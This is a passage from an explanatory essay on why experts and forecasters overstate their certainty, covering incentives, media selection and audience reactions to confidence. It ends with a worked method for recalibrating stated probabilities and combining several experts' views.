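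Clients may realise she is doing this and stop taking her forecasts at face value. In the model, she can then credibly tell them only roughly what she knows, for example that growth will be above or below the consensus. Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude that wanting to look like a good forecaster can make an analyst a poor one. They recall with some irony a 1995 report in *The Economist* that a group of London dustmen had forecast the economy surprisingly well.

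Most experts feel both pressures at once. In *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011) model a forecaster who gives some weight to her reputation and the rest to winning. Their formula gives these results for the same economist.

| Weight on reputation | Weight on her private information | Her forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62% | 3.2% |
| 20% | 50% | 3.0% (honest) |
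| 40% | 26% | 2.5% |
| Approaching 50% | Approaching 0% | Approaching 2.0% |

She is honest only if the two pressures cancel out, which in this example requires a weight of exactly 20% on reputation. With less weight she exaggerates, and with more she moves towards the consensus. Exaggeration should therefore be most common where the public remembers who came first and forgets the size of everyone's errors. The *Wall Street Journal*, for instance, typically writes up the winner of its forecasting survey.

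Experts who know how good they are may also exaggerate out of concern for their reputation. A forecaster with excellent information should often be far from the consensus, so a bold forecast can look like a sign of talent. Ottaviani and Sørensen therefore expect forecasters who are unsure of their ability to stay near the consensus and those who know it well to exaggerate. This may be why other studies have found that older economic forecasters depart from the consensus more. One of those studies also found that older forecasters were less accurate.

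An expert may overstate her certainty to fit in with a confident consensus. If she privately thinks a claim is 75% likely while nearly everyone in her field says 95%, the wish to look well informed would push her stated figure above 75%. A listener who then counts her as another independent voice for the consensus is mistaken.

### Do real forecasters exaggerate?

Marinovic and colleagues tested their model on 1,318 forecasts of American economic growth that *Business Week* collected between 1972 and 2004. They estimated that the forecasters gave their private information about 27% weight, when its quality justified 13%. The forecasters therefore seemed to care much more about winning the contest than about their reputations, and the data were consistent with their caring only about winning.

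However, economists who sincerely overrated their own information would produce the same pattern, as Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge. Forecasters who started from different assumptions about the economy would also appear to exaggerate. The estimate shows that the forecasts were too far from the consensus, but it cannot show that the forecasters knew this.

Studies of stock analysts use a simpler test. An honest analyst's forecast shouldn't help anyone predict the direction of her error, but if she exaggerates, her forecasts above the consensus will tend to be too high and those below it too low. Several studies have found this pattern. But a study of analysts' recommendations to buy or sell shares found that the market reacts more strongly to those far from the consensus, which suggests that analysts usually stay close to it and depart from it only when they have good reason.

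Comparing public forecasts with anonymous ones should help separate strategy from belief, because a forecaster gains no fame from an anonymous forecast. Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts in the Philadelphia Fed's anonymous survey were more spread out than those in a survey that names its forecasters. This counts against the idea that economists exaggerate only for show, but it is not conclusive, because people in the industry say that forecasters often send the anonymous survey the same numbers they have prepared for the public.

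In a laboratory experiment, researchers know what each speaker knows because they supply the information. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani had some participants report on an uncertain situation and others judge, once the truth came out, how well informed the reporters were. As the theory of reputation predicts, reporters were more truthful when the situation was more uncertain, because there was less of a consensus to repeat in place of their own information. They were also more truthful when the judges assumed that reporters always told the truth.

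But many reporters told the truth even when misreporting would have served them better. The judges also gave too much credit for reports that turned out to be right, as though an accurate report had to be an honest one. This mistake made misreporting less worthwhile and so led to better information. The experiment tested only the reputational pressure, but it shows that a listener should not assume that every expert with a motive to exaggerate is doing so.

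### Selling advice

Advisers who depend on customers have a more direct reason to sound sure. Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, ran experiments in which some participants sold advice to others. Advisers competed with other sellers in one experiment and were each paired with a single customer in another. They were overconfident in both, and their overconfidence helped them sell, but they were more overconfident when they competed. In a further experiment, competition had this effect even when some advisers were better than others.

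Moore had described an experiment of this kind at a conference in 2009. Volunteers earned money by guessing people's weights from photographs, and in each of eight rounds they could buy advice from one of four other volunteers. Buyers could see how confident each adviser was but not which weights the adviser had chosen, according to Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, which reprints a *New Scientist* report. The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start, and advisers' answers became more precise as the game went on. The answers did not become more precise when buyers could only accept or refuse a single adviser's advice.

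The comparison with a single adviser is the most useful part of these experiments. People who judge weights from photographs are probably overconfident for the psychological reasons already described, but those reasons apply with or without a competitor, so the additional certainty that competing advisers express must come from the competition. It might still not be deliberate, since someone who loses a sale to a surer rival could talk herself into feeling surer too.

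Advisers were overconfident even without competitors, so removing competition would reduce excess certainty but not eliminate it. The participants were guessing weights for small rewards and had no professional reputation to protect. A consultant has more to gain from a sale but also more to lose from a public mistake, and these experiments cannot show which matters more.

### Status

Experts who have nothing to sell may still gain from sounding sure. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) reviews earlier research which found that confident people have more influence over others and seem more competent. Cameron Anderson and colleagues (2012) found that confident people gain status in groups more easily. A committee member who says "I'm certain" may therefore gain standing immediately, while the group may take years to learn whether she was right.

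In the race between two forecasters, exaggeration carries some penalty because a bad score reduces the bonus. But colleagues can award status without checking the forecast, and if they do so before the outcome is known, there may be no such penalty.

### Moving an audience

An expert who wants people to do something has a reason to overstate claims that would persuade them to do it. Sam Wang's election site, which was meant to guide readers' political effort, kept showing a number he no longer believed.

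The best evidence on this motive concerns stock analysts. According to Marinovic and colleagues, a favourable forecast can win the analyst's firm investment-banking business from the company it describes, generate commissions when clients trade, and keep the company's managers willing to talk. Historically, more optimistic analysts have had more successful careers, even after researchers controlled for accuracy. Managers who forecast their own company's earnings have a similar interest in looking optimistic, as do the heads of AI companies when they predict what their products will do.

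An analyst courting business is too optimistic every year, whereas one competing for attention may be too pessimistic one year and too optimistic the next. Competition encourages analysts to exaggerate for attention, but it seems to limit the optimism meant to win business. When mergers reduced the number of firms covering a company, the remaining analysts became more biased. A listener should therefore consider what an expert wants the audience to do, as well as whom she is competing with.

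### Does exposure punish exaggerators?

One objection is that exaggerating should not work for long, because confident experts who turn out to be wrong lose their audience. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues found support for this in experiments where they described witnesses' testimony to participants. An error damaged a confident witness's credibility much more than a hesitant one's.

Sah and colleagues tested the objection in two experiments with real rewards for accuracy. In the first, 184 people guessed the weights of people in photographs and could revise each guess after hearing from a fictitious adviser. The adviser was about 95% sure for some participants and about 30% sure for others. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either right every time or wrong every time, and participants learned the true weight after each one.

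At the end, they rated their adviser's credibility on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Adviser | Very sure | Not very sure |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Always wrong | 2.23 | 2.84 |

Confident advisers who were exposed as wrong received the lowest ratings of all. The researchers also measured advisers' influence by how far participants moved their guesses towards the advice. Advisers who had been wrong had less influence than those who had been right, but the overconfident ones lost no more influence than the hesitant ones who had made the same errors.

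The second experiment, with 377 people, varied how easily participants could check their adviser. When they learned for free how accurate the advice had been, the adviser's confidence made no significant difference to how far they followed it. When they got no feedback, they moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's advice and 60% towards a hesitant one's, whether or not the advice was accurate.

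In a third version, participants could give up one lottery ticket per photograph, half the most they could earn from it, to learn how accurate their adviser was. They did so only about 22% of the time. Only 35% of those with a confident adviser ever checked, compared with 53% of those with a hesitant one. A speaker can therefore lower the risk of being found out just by sounding sure.

Confident advisers had about twice as much influence as hesitant ones among participants who never paid for feedback, but confidence made no difference among those who did. This comparison is weaker evidence than the others, because participants chose whether to pay, and those who did may have been more careful in general.

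Bad advisers were easier to expose in the experiment than they usually are. They were wrong five times in a row, and anyone with access to the feedback could see exactly how far off they were. An expert who says she is 95% sure and is right 70% of the time is much harder to catch. If she makes five unrelated claims, there is a 53% chance that at most one will be wrong, and a listener could easily blame a single error on bad luck. She can also explain it away, as Tetlock's experts did.

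In Moore's 2009 experiment, buyers choosing between several advisers tended to avoid those who had been wrong, but they cared more about confidence. The risk of being proved wrong therefore deters experts from overstating their certainty when their record is free, clear and quickly available, as it is for someone who forecasts tomorrow's rain. It only weakly deters an expert who predicts events ten years away.

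## Who gets heard, and how audiences respond to certainty

Even if every expert stated exactly what she believed, the public would still hear more certainty than experts as a whole feel, because producers, editors and readers tend to choose the surer experts to listen to.

### Who gets quoted

Suppose 100 experts estimate the chance of a recession next year. Ninety say 50%, and ten say 95%. Journalists find the ten more interesting and quote each of them five times as often as each of the others. The ten then supply 50 quotations for every 90 from the majority, or 36% of the total. The average estimate is 54.5% across the experts but 66% across the quotations, even though nobody has exaggerated.

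| How much more often journalists quote the extreme experts | Share of quotations that are extreme | Average probability quoted |
|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 10% | 54.5% |
| Twice as often | 18% | 58% |
| 5 times | 36% | 66% |
| 10 times | 53% | 74% |
| 20 times | 69% | 81% |

The calculation also works in reverse, from the share of quotations that are extreme to the share of experts who are. If half the quotations a reader sees are extreme, and journalists are five times as likely to quote an extreme expert as any other, only one expert in six holds an extreme view, though readers rarely know that ratio. Tetlock's modest correlation between prominence and overconfidence is a reason to think that journalists prefer extreme experts, but it doesn't measure how strong the preference is.

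Extreme experts may also disagree with each other. If ten say 95%, ten say 5% and the other eighty say 50%, the same five-to-one preference makes 56% of quotations extreme. A reader who averages the quotations still gets the field's average of 50%, but she will probably think the field is split into two opposing camps, when four experts in five are undecided.

Readers also help select who gets heard by deciding what to pass on. In *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) used software to rate how uncertain about 2.2 million Twitter posts about scientific findings sounded. Users whose posts sounded one standard deviation more uncertain got about 10% fewer retweets. Among posts by the same user, the difference was about 4%, which is a better guide to the effect of wording because it doesn't reflect differences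 between users. That effect is small, but the researchers estimate that a user would need about 43,000 extra followers to gain as much.

They then had ChatGPT write a sure and an unsure version of ten of the posts and showed them to 292 people. One original post reported that a probiotic "may increase" the absorption of amino acids from protein. In the sure version, a study "unequivocally demonstrates" that the probiotic "significantly enhances" absorption, and in the unsure version it "might potentially enhance" it. People trusted the unsure versions less and were somewhat less willing to share them. In this case, the version with the advantage also claimed more than the original.

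### Experts who called the last crisis

After the 2008 financial crisis, journalists sought out the economists who had predicted it. But Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that a correct prediction of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Extreme events are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all the available information seldom predicts one. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that forecasters who overreact to what they see predict extreme events more often, so they are more likely to be right when one happens.

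Suppose a market crashes in one year out of ten. Ninety careful forecasters have a little skill, and each predicts a crash in 4% of the years when one comes and 1% of the years when none does. Ten bold forecasters have no skill, and each predicts a crash in half of all years. When a crash comes, an average of 3.6 careful forecasters and 5 bold ones have predicted it. If journalists then interview the forecasters who predicted it, about 58% of the people they interview are bold, even though bold forecasters are wrong in half of all years, compared with about one year in ten for careful ones.

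A second success makes it even more likely that the forecaster is bold. About 95% of forecasters who call two crashes in a row are bold, because a careful forecaster almost never predicts two. This result depends on the numbers. If the field included someone who caught most crashes and rarely gave a false alarm, two hits would point to her, but a listener who counted only hits could not tell her from the others.

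Denrell and Fang tested the idea on forecasts of interest rates and inflation that *The Wall Street Journal* published between mid-2002 and mid-2005. For each forecaster, they counted the times when both the forecast and the outcome were more than 20% away from the average prediction. Forecasters with more of these hits tended to have larger errors overall (r = 0.53). Denrell adds in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), an interview with *Harvard Business Review*, that the forecaster with the most hits, six, had the worst record. That forecaster's predictions were off by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

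The most accurate forecaster in the last period was Sung Won Sohn, one of the few to predict high inflation. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker who couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the previous two periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

A critic on the investors' blog Daily Speculations objected that three years is a short record, and that the measure itself produces the result, because anyone who often strays from the average will make larger errors. The first objection is fair, since bold forecasters might have done better in a period with more shocks. The second is true but barely weakens the practical lesson. Listeners choose experts by their hits, and if experts get hits mainly by straying often, listeners will choose people with large errors.

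Denrell chose the *Journal* survey because he thought its forecasters had no reason to be optimistic, but the newspaper publicizes the winner, which gives them a reason to be bold. So some of what he and Fang call poor judgement may have been strategy. His claim that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all" goes further than three years of data can support.

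In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, the statisticians Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) showed how misleading it is to judge forecasters only after extreme events. They simulated 10,000 outcomes averaging zero and compared three forecasters. The first knew everything that could be known in advance. The second always predicted the average. The third, the "extremist", knew as much as the first but added 2.5 to every forecast.

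| Forecaster | Average miss, all outcomes | Average miss, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always predicts the average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

Across all outcomes, the extremist's errors were about four times as large as the best forecaster's, but the extremist ranked first on the highest 5% of outcomes. Lerch and colleagues write that if people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy".

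They point out that the problem goes away if the checker groups cases by what the forecaster said instead of by what happened. A listener should therefore ask what share of the crashes an expert predicted came true, rather than what share of actual crashes she predicted. In the made-up market above, the bold forecasters predicted half of all crashes, but only 10% of their warnings came true, compared with 31% for the careful forecasters, who predicted 4% of crashes.

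Experts can be prosecuted for failing to warn. An earthquake in the Italian city of L'Aquila killed 309 people in 2009, and in 2012 a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning the public. The scientists were acquitted on appeal, and Italy's supreme court upheld their acquittal in 2015. Seismologists are unlikely to be tried for a false alarm, so cautious ones might start warning too often.

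### What wins followers

Journalists might be giving the public confident experts that it doesn't want. To find out, Smith and Wooten (2013), in *Pundits*, studied Twitter, where people choose pundits for themselves. They collected over a billion posts from around the 2012 baseball playoffs and used software to pick out 1.6 million predictions. They measured confidence by the strength of the verb, so they counted a prediction that one team would "destroy" another as confident, but not one that used "beat".

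Smith and Wooten estimated that professional pundits would gain about 3.5% more followers by predicting every game correctly and almost 17% more by being confident every time. For amateurs who described themselves as sports experts, the figures were 7% and almost 20%. Amateurs have no network or newspaper telling them how to sound, so Smith and Wooten concluded that the demand for confidence comes from the audience. According to the news site Science 2.0, the professionals were right 47% of the time and the amateurs 45%, both below the 50% expected from flipping a coin.

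Smith and Wooten allowed for the age of each account and how much it posted, but they still found only a correlation. Pundits gain followers over years, so their language during a few weeks of baseball cannot have won them most of their audience. Popular people may feel freer to boast. The word "destroy" also describes the margin of victory more than its probability. The 3.5% figure is an extrapolation, since nobody came close to perfect accuracy.

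Followers would also have had little reason to reward accuracy over so short a period. ESPN's account made 27 predictions and got 41% of them right, and coin flips would produce a record that bad more than one time in five. Followers may have ignored accuracy because they couldn't judge it, or because they wanted entertainment. To find out whether people prefer certainty when they need good advice, researchers have to give them a reason to want the right answer.

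### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

People often assume that a more confident-sounding speaker knows more. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic, and it is reasonable up to a point. *Leadership & overconfidence* (Moore and Bazerman, 2022) cites a review which found that confident people usually perform better, though the link is weak. A listener who knows nothing else about two advisers therefore has a slight reason to favour the more confident one.

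But people keep relying on confidence even when they know it means nothing. Moore and Bazerman describe an experiment by Elizabeth Tenney, Jennifer Logg and Moore in which participants took a maths test. The researchers told some that they had done very well and others that they had done poorly, then gave everyone an equivalent test. Observers bet money on which group would do better on the second test. They knew that the researchers had assigned confidence at random, but still bet on the confident group. The two groups performed about equally, and the observers lost money.

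The observers' mistake was partly about the effect of confidence, since many people believe that feeling sure improves performance. That belief matters less for forecasts, because an economist's confidence cannot change whether a recession comes. A listener who trusts an economist because she is confident must be assuming that her confidence reflects knowledge.

### Being unsure of yourself and unsure of the outcome

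An adviser can express uncertainty about her own judgement or about the event, and listeners treat the two differently. Gaertig and Simmons (2018, *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*) ran 11 studies in which 4,806 people received advice and then predicted an uncertain event. Participants rated the advice in most studies and chose between advisers in two.

Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) describes how participants rated advisers who made sports predictions. Some advisers sounded certain, saying "The Chicago Cubs will win this game." Participants gave lower ratings to advisers who began with "I am not sure, but I think". But when advisers gave the Cubs a 57% chance, called them "more likely" to win, or predicted that two basketball teams would score between 197 and 217 points, participants rated the advice as highly as certain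 advice, or higher. When they had to choose between two advisers, most chose the one whose advice was uncertain. The exception was "probably", which people disliked when an otherwise confident adviser used it.

An adviser could express the same state of knowledge as "I am not sure" or "57%". "I am not sure" draws attention to what the adviser doesn't know, while "57%" sounds like the result of an analysis. The number is also more useful, because a bettor can compare it with the odds.

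These results seem to conflict with the experiments by Sah and colleagues, in which people without feedback followed a confident adviser much more closely than a hesitant one. The hesitant adviser also gave a number, about 30%. The difference is probably due to the task. People know that no one can be sure who will win a baseball game, so an adviser who says 57% sounds like an expert. But someone could know what the person in a photograph weighs, so an adviser who is 30% sure sounds like a poor judge of weight. If this is right, an expert can safely give a modest probability when the audience understands that the question is hard, but if they think the answer is knowable, she may first have to explain why it isn't.

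People can also rate advice highly without acting on it. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice…*, tested whether people act on advice in 12 studies with 17,615 participants, who earned money for accurate predictions. Most predicted the scores or hits in upcoming games, and others predicted COVID-19 deaths or survey respondents' answers. Participants made their own prediction, saw an adviser's best guess, and in most of the studies chose which of the two to submit. For some, the best guess came with a range, such as a 75% chance that two football teams would score between 30 and 60 points in total.

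In the ten sports studies, people were about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the adviser's prediction over their own when the adviser's included a range. The effect was in this direction in nine of the studies and statistically significant in five. The gain is small, but it should reassure advisers who fear that giving a range will lose them many listeners. The adviser was usually a statistical model, and people may expect a range from a model more than from a person, though the two studies in which participants thought the adviser was human did not contradict the overall pattern.

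The effect did not depend on whether the advice was good. In some of the studies, Gaertig and Simmons generated the advice at random, and a range made people no less inclined to follow it. A range can therefore make bad advice seem credible, much as a confident voice can. Unlike a confident voice, though, ranges can be checked later by counting how many contained the answer, as researchers did with the finance chiefs.

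Hedging in words is more likely to reduce trust than giving numbers. Stavrova's participants trusted the "might potentially" posts less, and her team cites earlier experiments in which verbal hedges slightly reduced trust while numerical ranges did not. But hedging in words doesn't always reduce trust. A 2025 review, *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, describes an experiment in which students read news articles about cancer research. When the scientist who had done the research pointed out its limitations, students found the scientist more trustworthy and no less expert. A specific limitation, such as a small sample, explains why the scientist is unsure, which "might potentially" does not.

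### Listeners who already have a view

On contested subjects, the same admission of uncertainty can raise trust in some listeners and lower it in others, as Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) found in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*.

In their first experiment, 600 Americans said how safe they thought COVID-19 vaccines were. Each then read a randomly assigned statement reporting either a link or no link between the vaccines and Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis. Half of the participants also read that the evidence was uncertain and why. The second experiment used the same design with 1,001 people, but the statements were about changes in extreme weather.

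Admitting uncertainty reduced people's trust in a statement and its source when the statement agreed with their beliefs, and increased it when the statement contradicted them. The stronger the agreement or contradiction, the larger the effect. This held on both sides of each issue, including among vaccine supporters and sceptics. Someone who thinks vaccines are safe may hear "the evidence is uncertain" as a retreat, while a sceptic may hear it as a concession to her view.

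Dries and colleagues measured trust straight after people read a short statement, with any uncertainty expressed in words. Numbers might have had a weaker effect. But their result suggests one reason experts with loyal followers find it hard to hedge. Most of those followers presumably agree with the expert already, so they are the listeners who will trust her less if she hedges. An expert testifying before a divided committee, or writing for readers who distrust her profession, has more to gain from admitting doubt. An expert who volunteers doubts to people who agree with her risks losing some of their trust, so her doubts are more likely to be sincere.

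### After a confident mistake

Audiences turn against confident advisers who prove wrong, but experiments by Tenney, Sah and their colleagues showed that this happens mainly when audiences can easily find out who was accurate. How easily they can find out depends partly on how the adviser expressed her certainty.

Sah's advisers stated their confidence as numbers. Someone who is 95% sure on five unrelated questions has about a 2% chance of being wrong on two or more of them, so a listener who sees two misses has good reason to complain. An adviser who conveyed confidence only by speaking loudly, sitting up straight and answering without hesitating would have made the same impression, but two misses out of five would not contradict anything she had said, and she could reply that she had only been giving her best guess.

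Moore and Bazerman explain that people can signal confidence through an expansive posture, a loud voice and a habit of interrupting, without making a claim that anyone can test. They make the same point about slogans, noting that it was safer for Joe Biden to promise to "build back better" than to promise a particular rate of economic growth. An expert who wants the benefits of certainty without the risk therefore has reason to act confident while avoiding testable claims.

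A speaker's manner is also a poor guide to what they believe. In experiments that Moore and Bazerman cite, how assertive people sounded was only weakly related to how confident they said they were or how likely they thought they were to be right. A listener who writes down an expert's exact words and ignores the delivery will lose little information and will have a record to check later.

### What an honest expert can do

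Moore and Bazerman advise leaders to "report uncertainties with confidence". An economist who thinks a recession is 70% likely could say, "I'm not sure, but we'll probably have a recession." She would do better to say, "I put the chance of a recession next year at 70%. Three of the five indicators I trust point to one, and the other two usually lag." Both answers are honest, but the second avoids the two phrases that people marked down in the baseball studies and gives a reason for the remaining doubt.

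Moore and Bazerman's best-known example is Jeff Bezos, who warned early investors in Amazon that there was a 70% chance they would lose all their money, and raised the money anyway. But people retell this story because Amazon succeeded, and we don't hear about equally candid founders who raised nothing. The experiments are better evidence that an expert can admit uncertainty without losing her audience.

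Admitting doubt does hurt experts who depend on attention. The 4% loss in retweets that Stavrova found is small for a scientist, but it recurs for a commentator, whose followers may also trust her less for admitting doubt. She can recover some of this by making a specific commitment that a vague rival will not make. David Halpern, the first head of the British government's Behavioural Insights Team, won over sceptics by promising that the team would close after two years unless it returned ten times its cost. It met the target. A promise like that sounds as confident as a slogan, and the audience can check whether the confidence was justified.

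## Turning a stated certainty into a probability you can use

David Halpern gave his audience a date on which they could check his promise. Most experts don't, so a listener who hears "I'm 95% sure" has to estimate how likely the claim is to be true. The procedure below starts with the record of similar experts, then takes into account what the listener already knows, the views of other experts and a forecast from outside the field. Suppose an economist says on television that she is 95% sure a recession will begin within a year.

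### Step one: correct the number

Recalibration means replacing a stated probability with the frequency at which similar claims have proved true. The usual formula, which *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) sets out, is a straight line in log odds:

corrected log odds = slope × stated log odds + intercept

A slope of 1 leaves the expert's certainty unchanged, a slope below 1 pulls it towards 50%, and a slope above 1 pushes it towards 0% or 100%. The intercept moves every answer up or down.

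Two results from Friedman's survey of national security officials are enough to draw such a line. Statements the officials rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and statements they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. In log odds, the stated probabilities are 2.20 and −2.20, and the observed frequencies are 0.28 and −0.75. The stated values are 4.39 units apart and the observed values only 1.04 apart, so the slope is 1.04 / 4.39, or 0.24. The intercept is the midpoint of 0.28 and −0.75, which is −0.24.

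corrected log odds = 0.24 × stated log odds − 0.24

The economist's stated 95% is equivalent to log odds of 2.94. Multiplying that by 0.24 gives 0.71, and subtracting 0.24 leaves 0.47, which is a probability of about 61%.

| Stated probability | Corrected by the line | How often the officials were right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 32% |
| 80% | 52% | 55% |
| 90% | 57% | 57% |
| 95% | 61% | 62% |
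| 99% | 70% | Not published |

The 10% and 90% rows match because the line was drawn through them. The line also comes within three points of the 80% and 95% rows, which are a fairer test.

Because the intercept is negative, even a stated 50% becomes 44%. Part of that shift comes from the officials' tendency to believe false statements, and part may come from the mix of statements Friedman chose. A listener who doubts that the shift applies to a new expert can drop the intercept, and a stated 95% then becomes 67% instead of 61%.

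Friedman more simply tells officials to treat anything they think likely as closer to 60% than 90%, and anything they think unlikely as closer to 40% than 10%. He tells them to do the same with advice from other people. This works for the officials he studied because their calibration line is so flat that everything they rated between 80% and 95% should be read as about 50% to 60%.

The line fails at a stated 100%. The log odds of 100% are infinite, and so is 0.24 times infinity, so the line returns 100%. But when the officials said 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. The line also turns 99.9% into about 80%, which is still too high. Capping the result fixes both problems, and for these officials the cap should be about 75%. Most winners of the AI forecasting tournaments run by the platform Metaculus similarly recalibrate their forecasts and then cap them at a minimum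 and a maximum, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval*.

The choice of line matters more than the arithmetic. The same stated 90% is worth very different amounts from the groups in earlier sections.

| Who says 90% | What it is worth |
|---|---|
| National security officials in a survey | 57% |
| Tetlock's political experts | About 70% |
| Good Judgment Project volunteers | About 80% |
| Weather forecasters | About 90% |
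| Canadian intelligence analysts | Almost 100% |

The volunteers' figure is interpolated between two results: their 80% claims came true 75% of the time, and their 95% claims about 85%. The Canadians were underconfident, so their probabilities should be moved further from 50%. Doubling their log odds turns 75% into 90% and 90% into 99%, which fits their record well.

A line therefore applies only to similar people answering similar questions. A television economist talking about next year is in roughly the same position as the officials, because she answers quickly and alone, although, unlike them, she chose her subject. An economist who has spent a month on a report that sceptical colleagues will review is closer to the Canadian analysts, and the officials' line would probably reduce her stated certainty too much.

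If an expert has a track record, it is a better guide to discounting her claims than any group's record. Suppose an analyst gave 90% to forty claims, of which thirty came true, and 10% to another forty, of which ten came true. Her log odds of ±2.20 should have been ±1.10, so her slope is 0.5 and her intercept is zero. Halving log odds means taking the square root of the odds, which is easy to do in one's head. Her 99%, or 99 to 1, becomes about 10 to 1, or 91%, and her 95%, or 19 to 1, becomes about 4.4 to 1, or 81%. But forty claims at each level is a small sample. If she is really right 75% of the time when she says 90%, chance alone could produce any result from about 61% to 89%.

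When an expert's certainty comes from a calculation, the listener should also allow for the chance that the calculation is unsound, using the formula from Ord and his colleagues.

### Step two: ask how much the statement should move you

The corrected 61% is the best guess of someone who knows nothing else about recessions. A listener who already has a view can update it by multiplying their existing odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the economist makes such a statement when it is true than when it is false.

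Suppose a listener thinks a recession has a 30% chance, which is odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. An economist then says she is certain one is coming. She sounds certain about 80% of the claims that turn out true, but also about 60% of those that turn out false, so her likelihood ratio is 80 / 60, or 1.33. Multiplying the listener's odds by this ratio gives new odds of 0.57, which raises the 30% only to 36%.

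Suppose a different economist uses the same words, but she sounds certain about only 20% of true claims and 1% of false ones. Her likelihood ratio is 20. The odds rise to 8.6, and the probability rises from 30% to 90%.

The careful economist stays silent or hedges on most true claims, so she looks less knowledgeable than her colleague. But her certainty is stronger evidence because she so rarely sounds certain about false claims. Small changes in how often an expert does that make a large difference to how strong the evidence is, as the table shows for an expert who sounds certain about 20% of true claims.

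| Share of false claims she sounds certain about | Likelihood ratio | A 30% view becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 90% |
| 5% | 4 | 63% |
| 10% | 2 | 46% |
| 20% | 1 | 30% |

Hedging should also change the listener's estimate. If the economist who is nearly always certain says she isn't sure this time, the ratio is 20 / 40, and the listener's probability should fall from 30% to 18%. If the careful economist says the same, it should fall only to 26%, because she hesitates about nearly everything.

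Few listeners can measure these rates exactly, but they can look up what the expert said about questions that have since been settled, and count how often the expert was sure of a true claim and how often of a false one. If there is no record, they can consider whether the expert would have said the same thing if the claim were false.

An expert's interests are a good guide to how far to discount a stated certainty. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), a philosopher's account of how a layperson can choose between rival authorities, cites a study of research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have been better at picking promising drugs, which would explain some of the gap. Still, because nearly every company-funded study reaches a favourable verdict, another one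 can't shift a reader's view very far, while an unfavourable one should shift it a lot.

Likelihood ratios also show why the officials' line is unsafe for unusual events. Friedman's article does not give the share of the statements in his study that were true. If half were, an official's 90% multiplied the odds by 0.57 / 0.43, or 1.33, the same as for the economist who is nearly always certain. For an event that happens one time in twenty, an official's 90% should then raise a listener's estimate from 5% to 6.5%, but the line would still give 57%. A listener who knows how often such events happen should therefore start from that frequency and use the likelihood ratio instead of the line.

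### Step three: combine several experts

Suppose two more economists appear on the same programme and agree. If all three work from separate evidence and each has a likelihood ratio of 4, the listener can multiply the ratios. One economist moves her from 30% to 63%, two to 87% and three to 96%. If the other two are repeating what the first told them, she should stay at 63%.

Under Goldman's general rule, the second expert's agreement multiplies the odds that the first is right by the chance that she would agree if the first were right, divided by the chance that she would agree if the first were wrong.

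| The second economist | Agrees when the claim is true | Agrees when it is false | Adds a ratio of | The 30% view becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always repeats the first | 100% | 100% | 1 | 63% |
| Repeats the first half the time, without checking | 50% | 50% | 1 | 63% |
| Checks the first one's reasoning and catches some errors | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 72% |
| Works from separate evidence | 20% | 5% | 4 | 87% |

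A second expert's agreement is useful only if she is more likely to agree with the first economist's claim when it is true than when it is false. If she disagrees half the time for reasons that have nothing to do with the truth, her agreement adds nothing. An expert who reads the first economist's argument, looks for holes and finds none does add something, even though she started from that argument.

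A minority can therefore outweigh a majority. Say a listener starts at 50%, and each independent source again has a ratio of 4. Ten experts who all rely on one report support a claim, and three who did separate work oppose it. The ten count as one source, so the odds are 4 to 64, and the claim has a 6% chance of being true. Goldman, for example, would not trust creationists over evolutionary biologists even if creationists were more numerous, because he thinks creationists depend more heavily on their leaders' opinions.

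The philosopher David Coady objects, in *When experts disagree*, that Goldman's rule about dependent opinions is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's opinion certainly counts for something in some cases. A person who chose her authority after comparing several has done some checking, and the listener can learn from her choice. But that only moves her from the first row of the table towards the third, and the main warning still applies to anyone counting how many people agree.

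Goldman lists the kinds of evidence a layperson can use when experts disagree: their arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and track records. Arguments are hard to use because they rest mostly on claims the layperson cannot check. She may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other never does, which is a modest sign that the first knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a weaker sign, because good debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing more.

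He thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a layperson can check an answer she could never have worked out. Someone without training can't predict whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day can look up and see. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, observers have reason to trust her next one without understanding her methods. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that laypeople will reliably reach a better justified judgement when experts conflict. This doubt is most plausible for theoretical disputes that never produce a visible result. For forecasts for a specific date, track records avoid most of the difficulty.

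### Why a group's average can be too cautious

Correcting one overconfident expert means moving her stated probability towards 50%. The Good Judgment Project's best method moved the average of many forecasts away from 50%.

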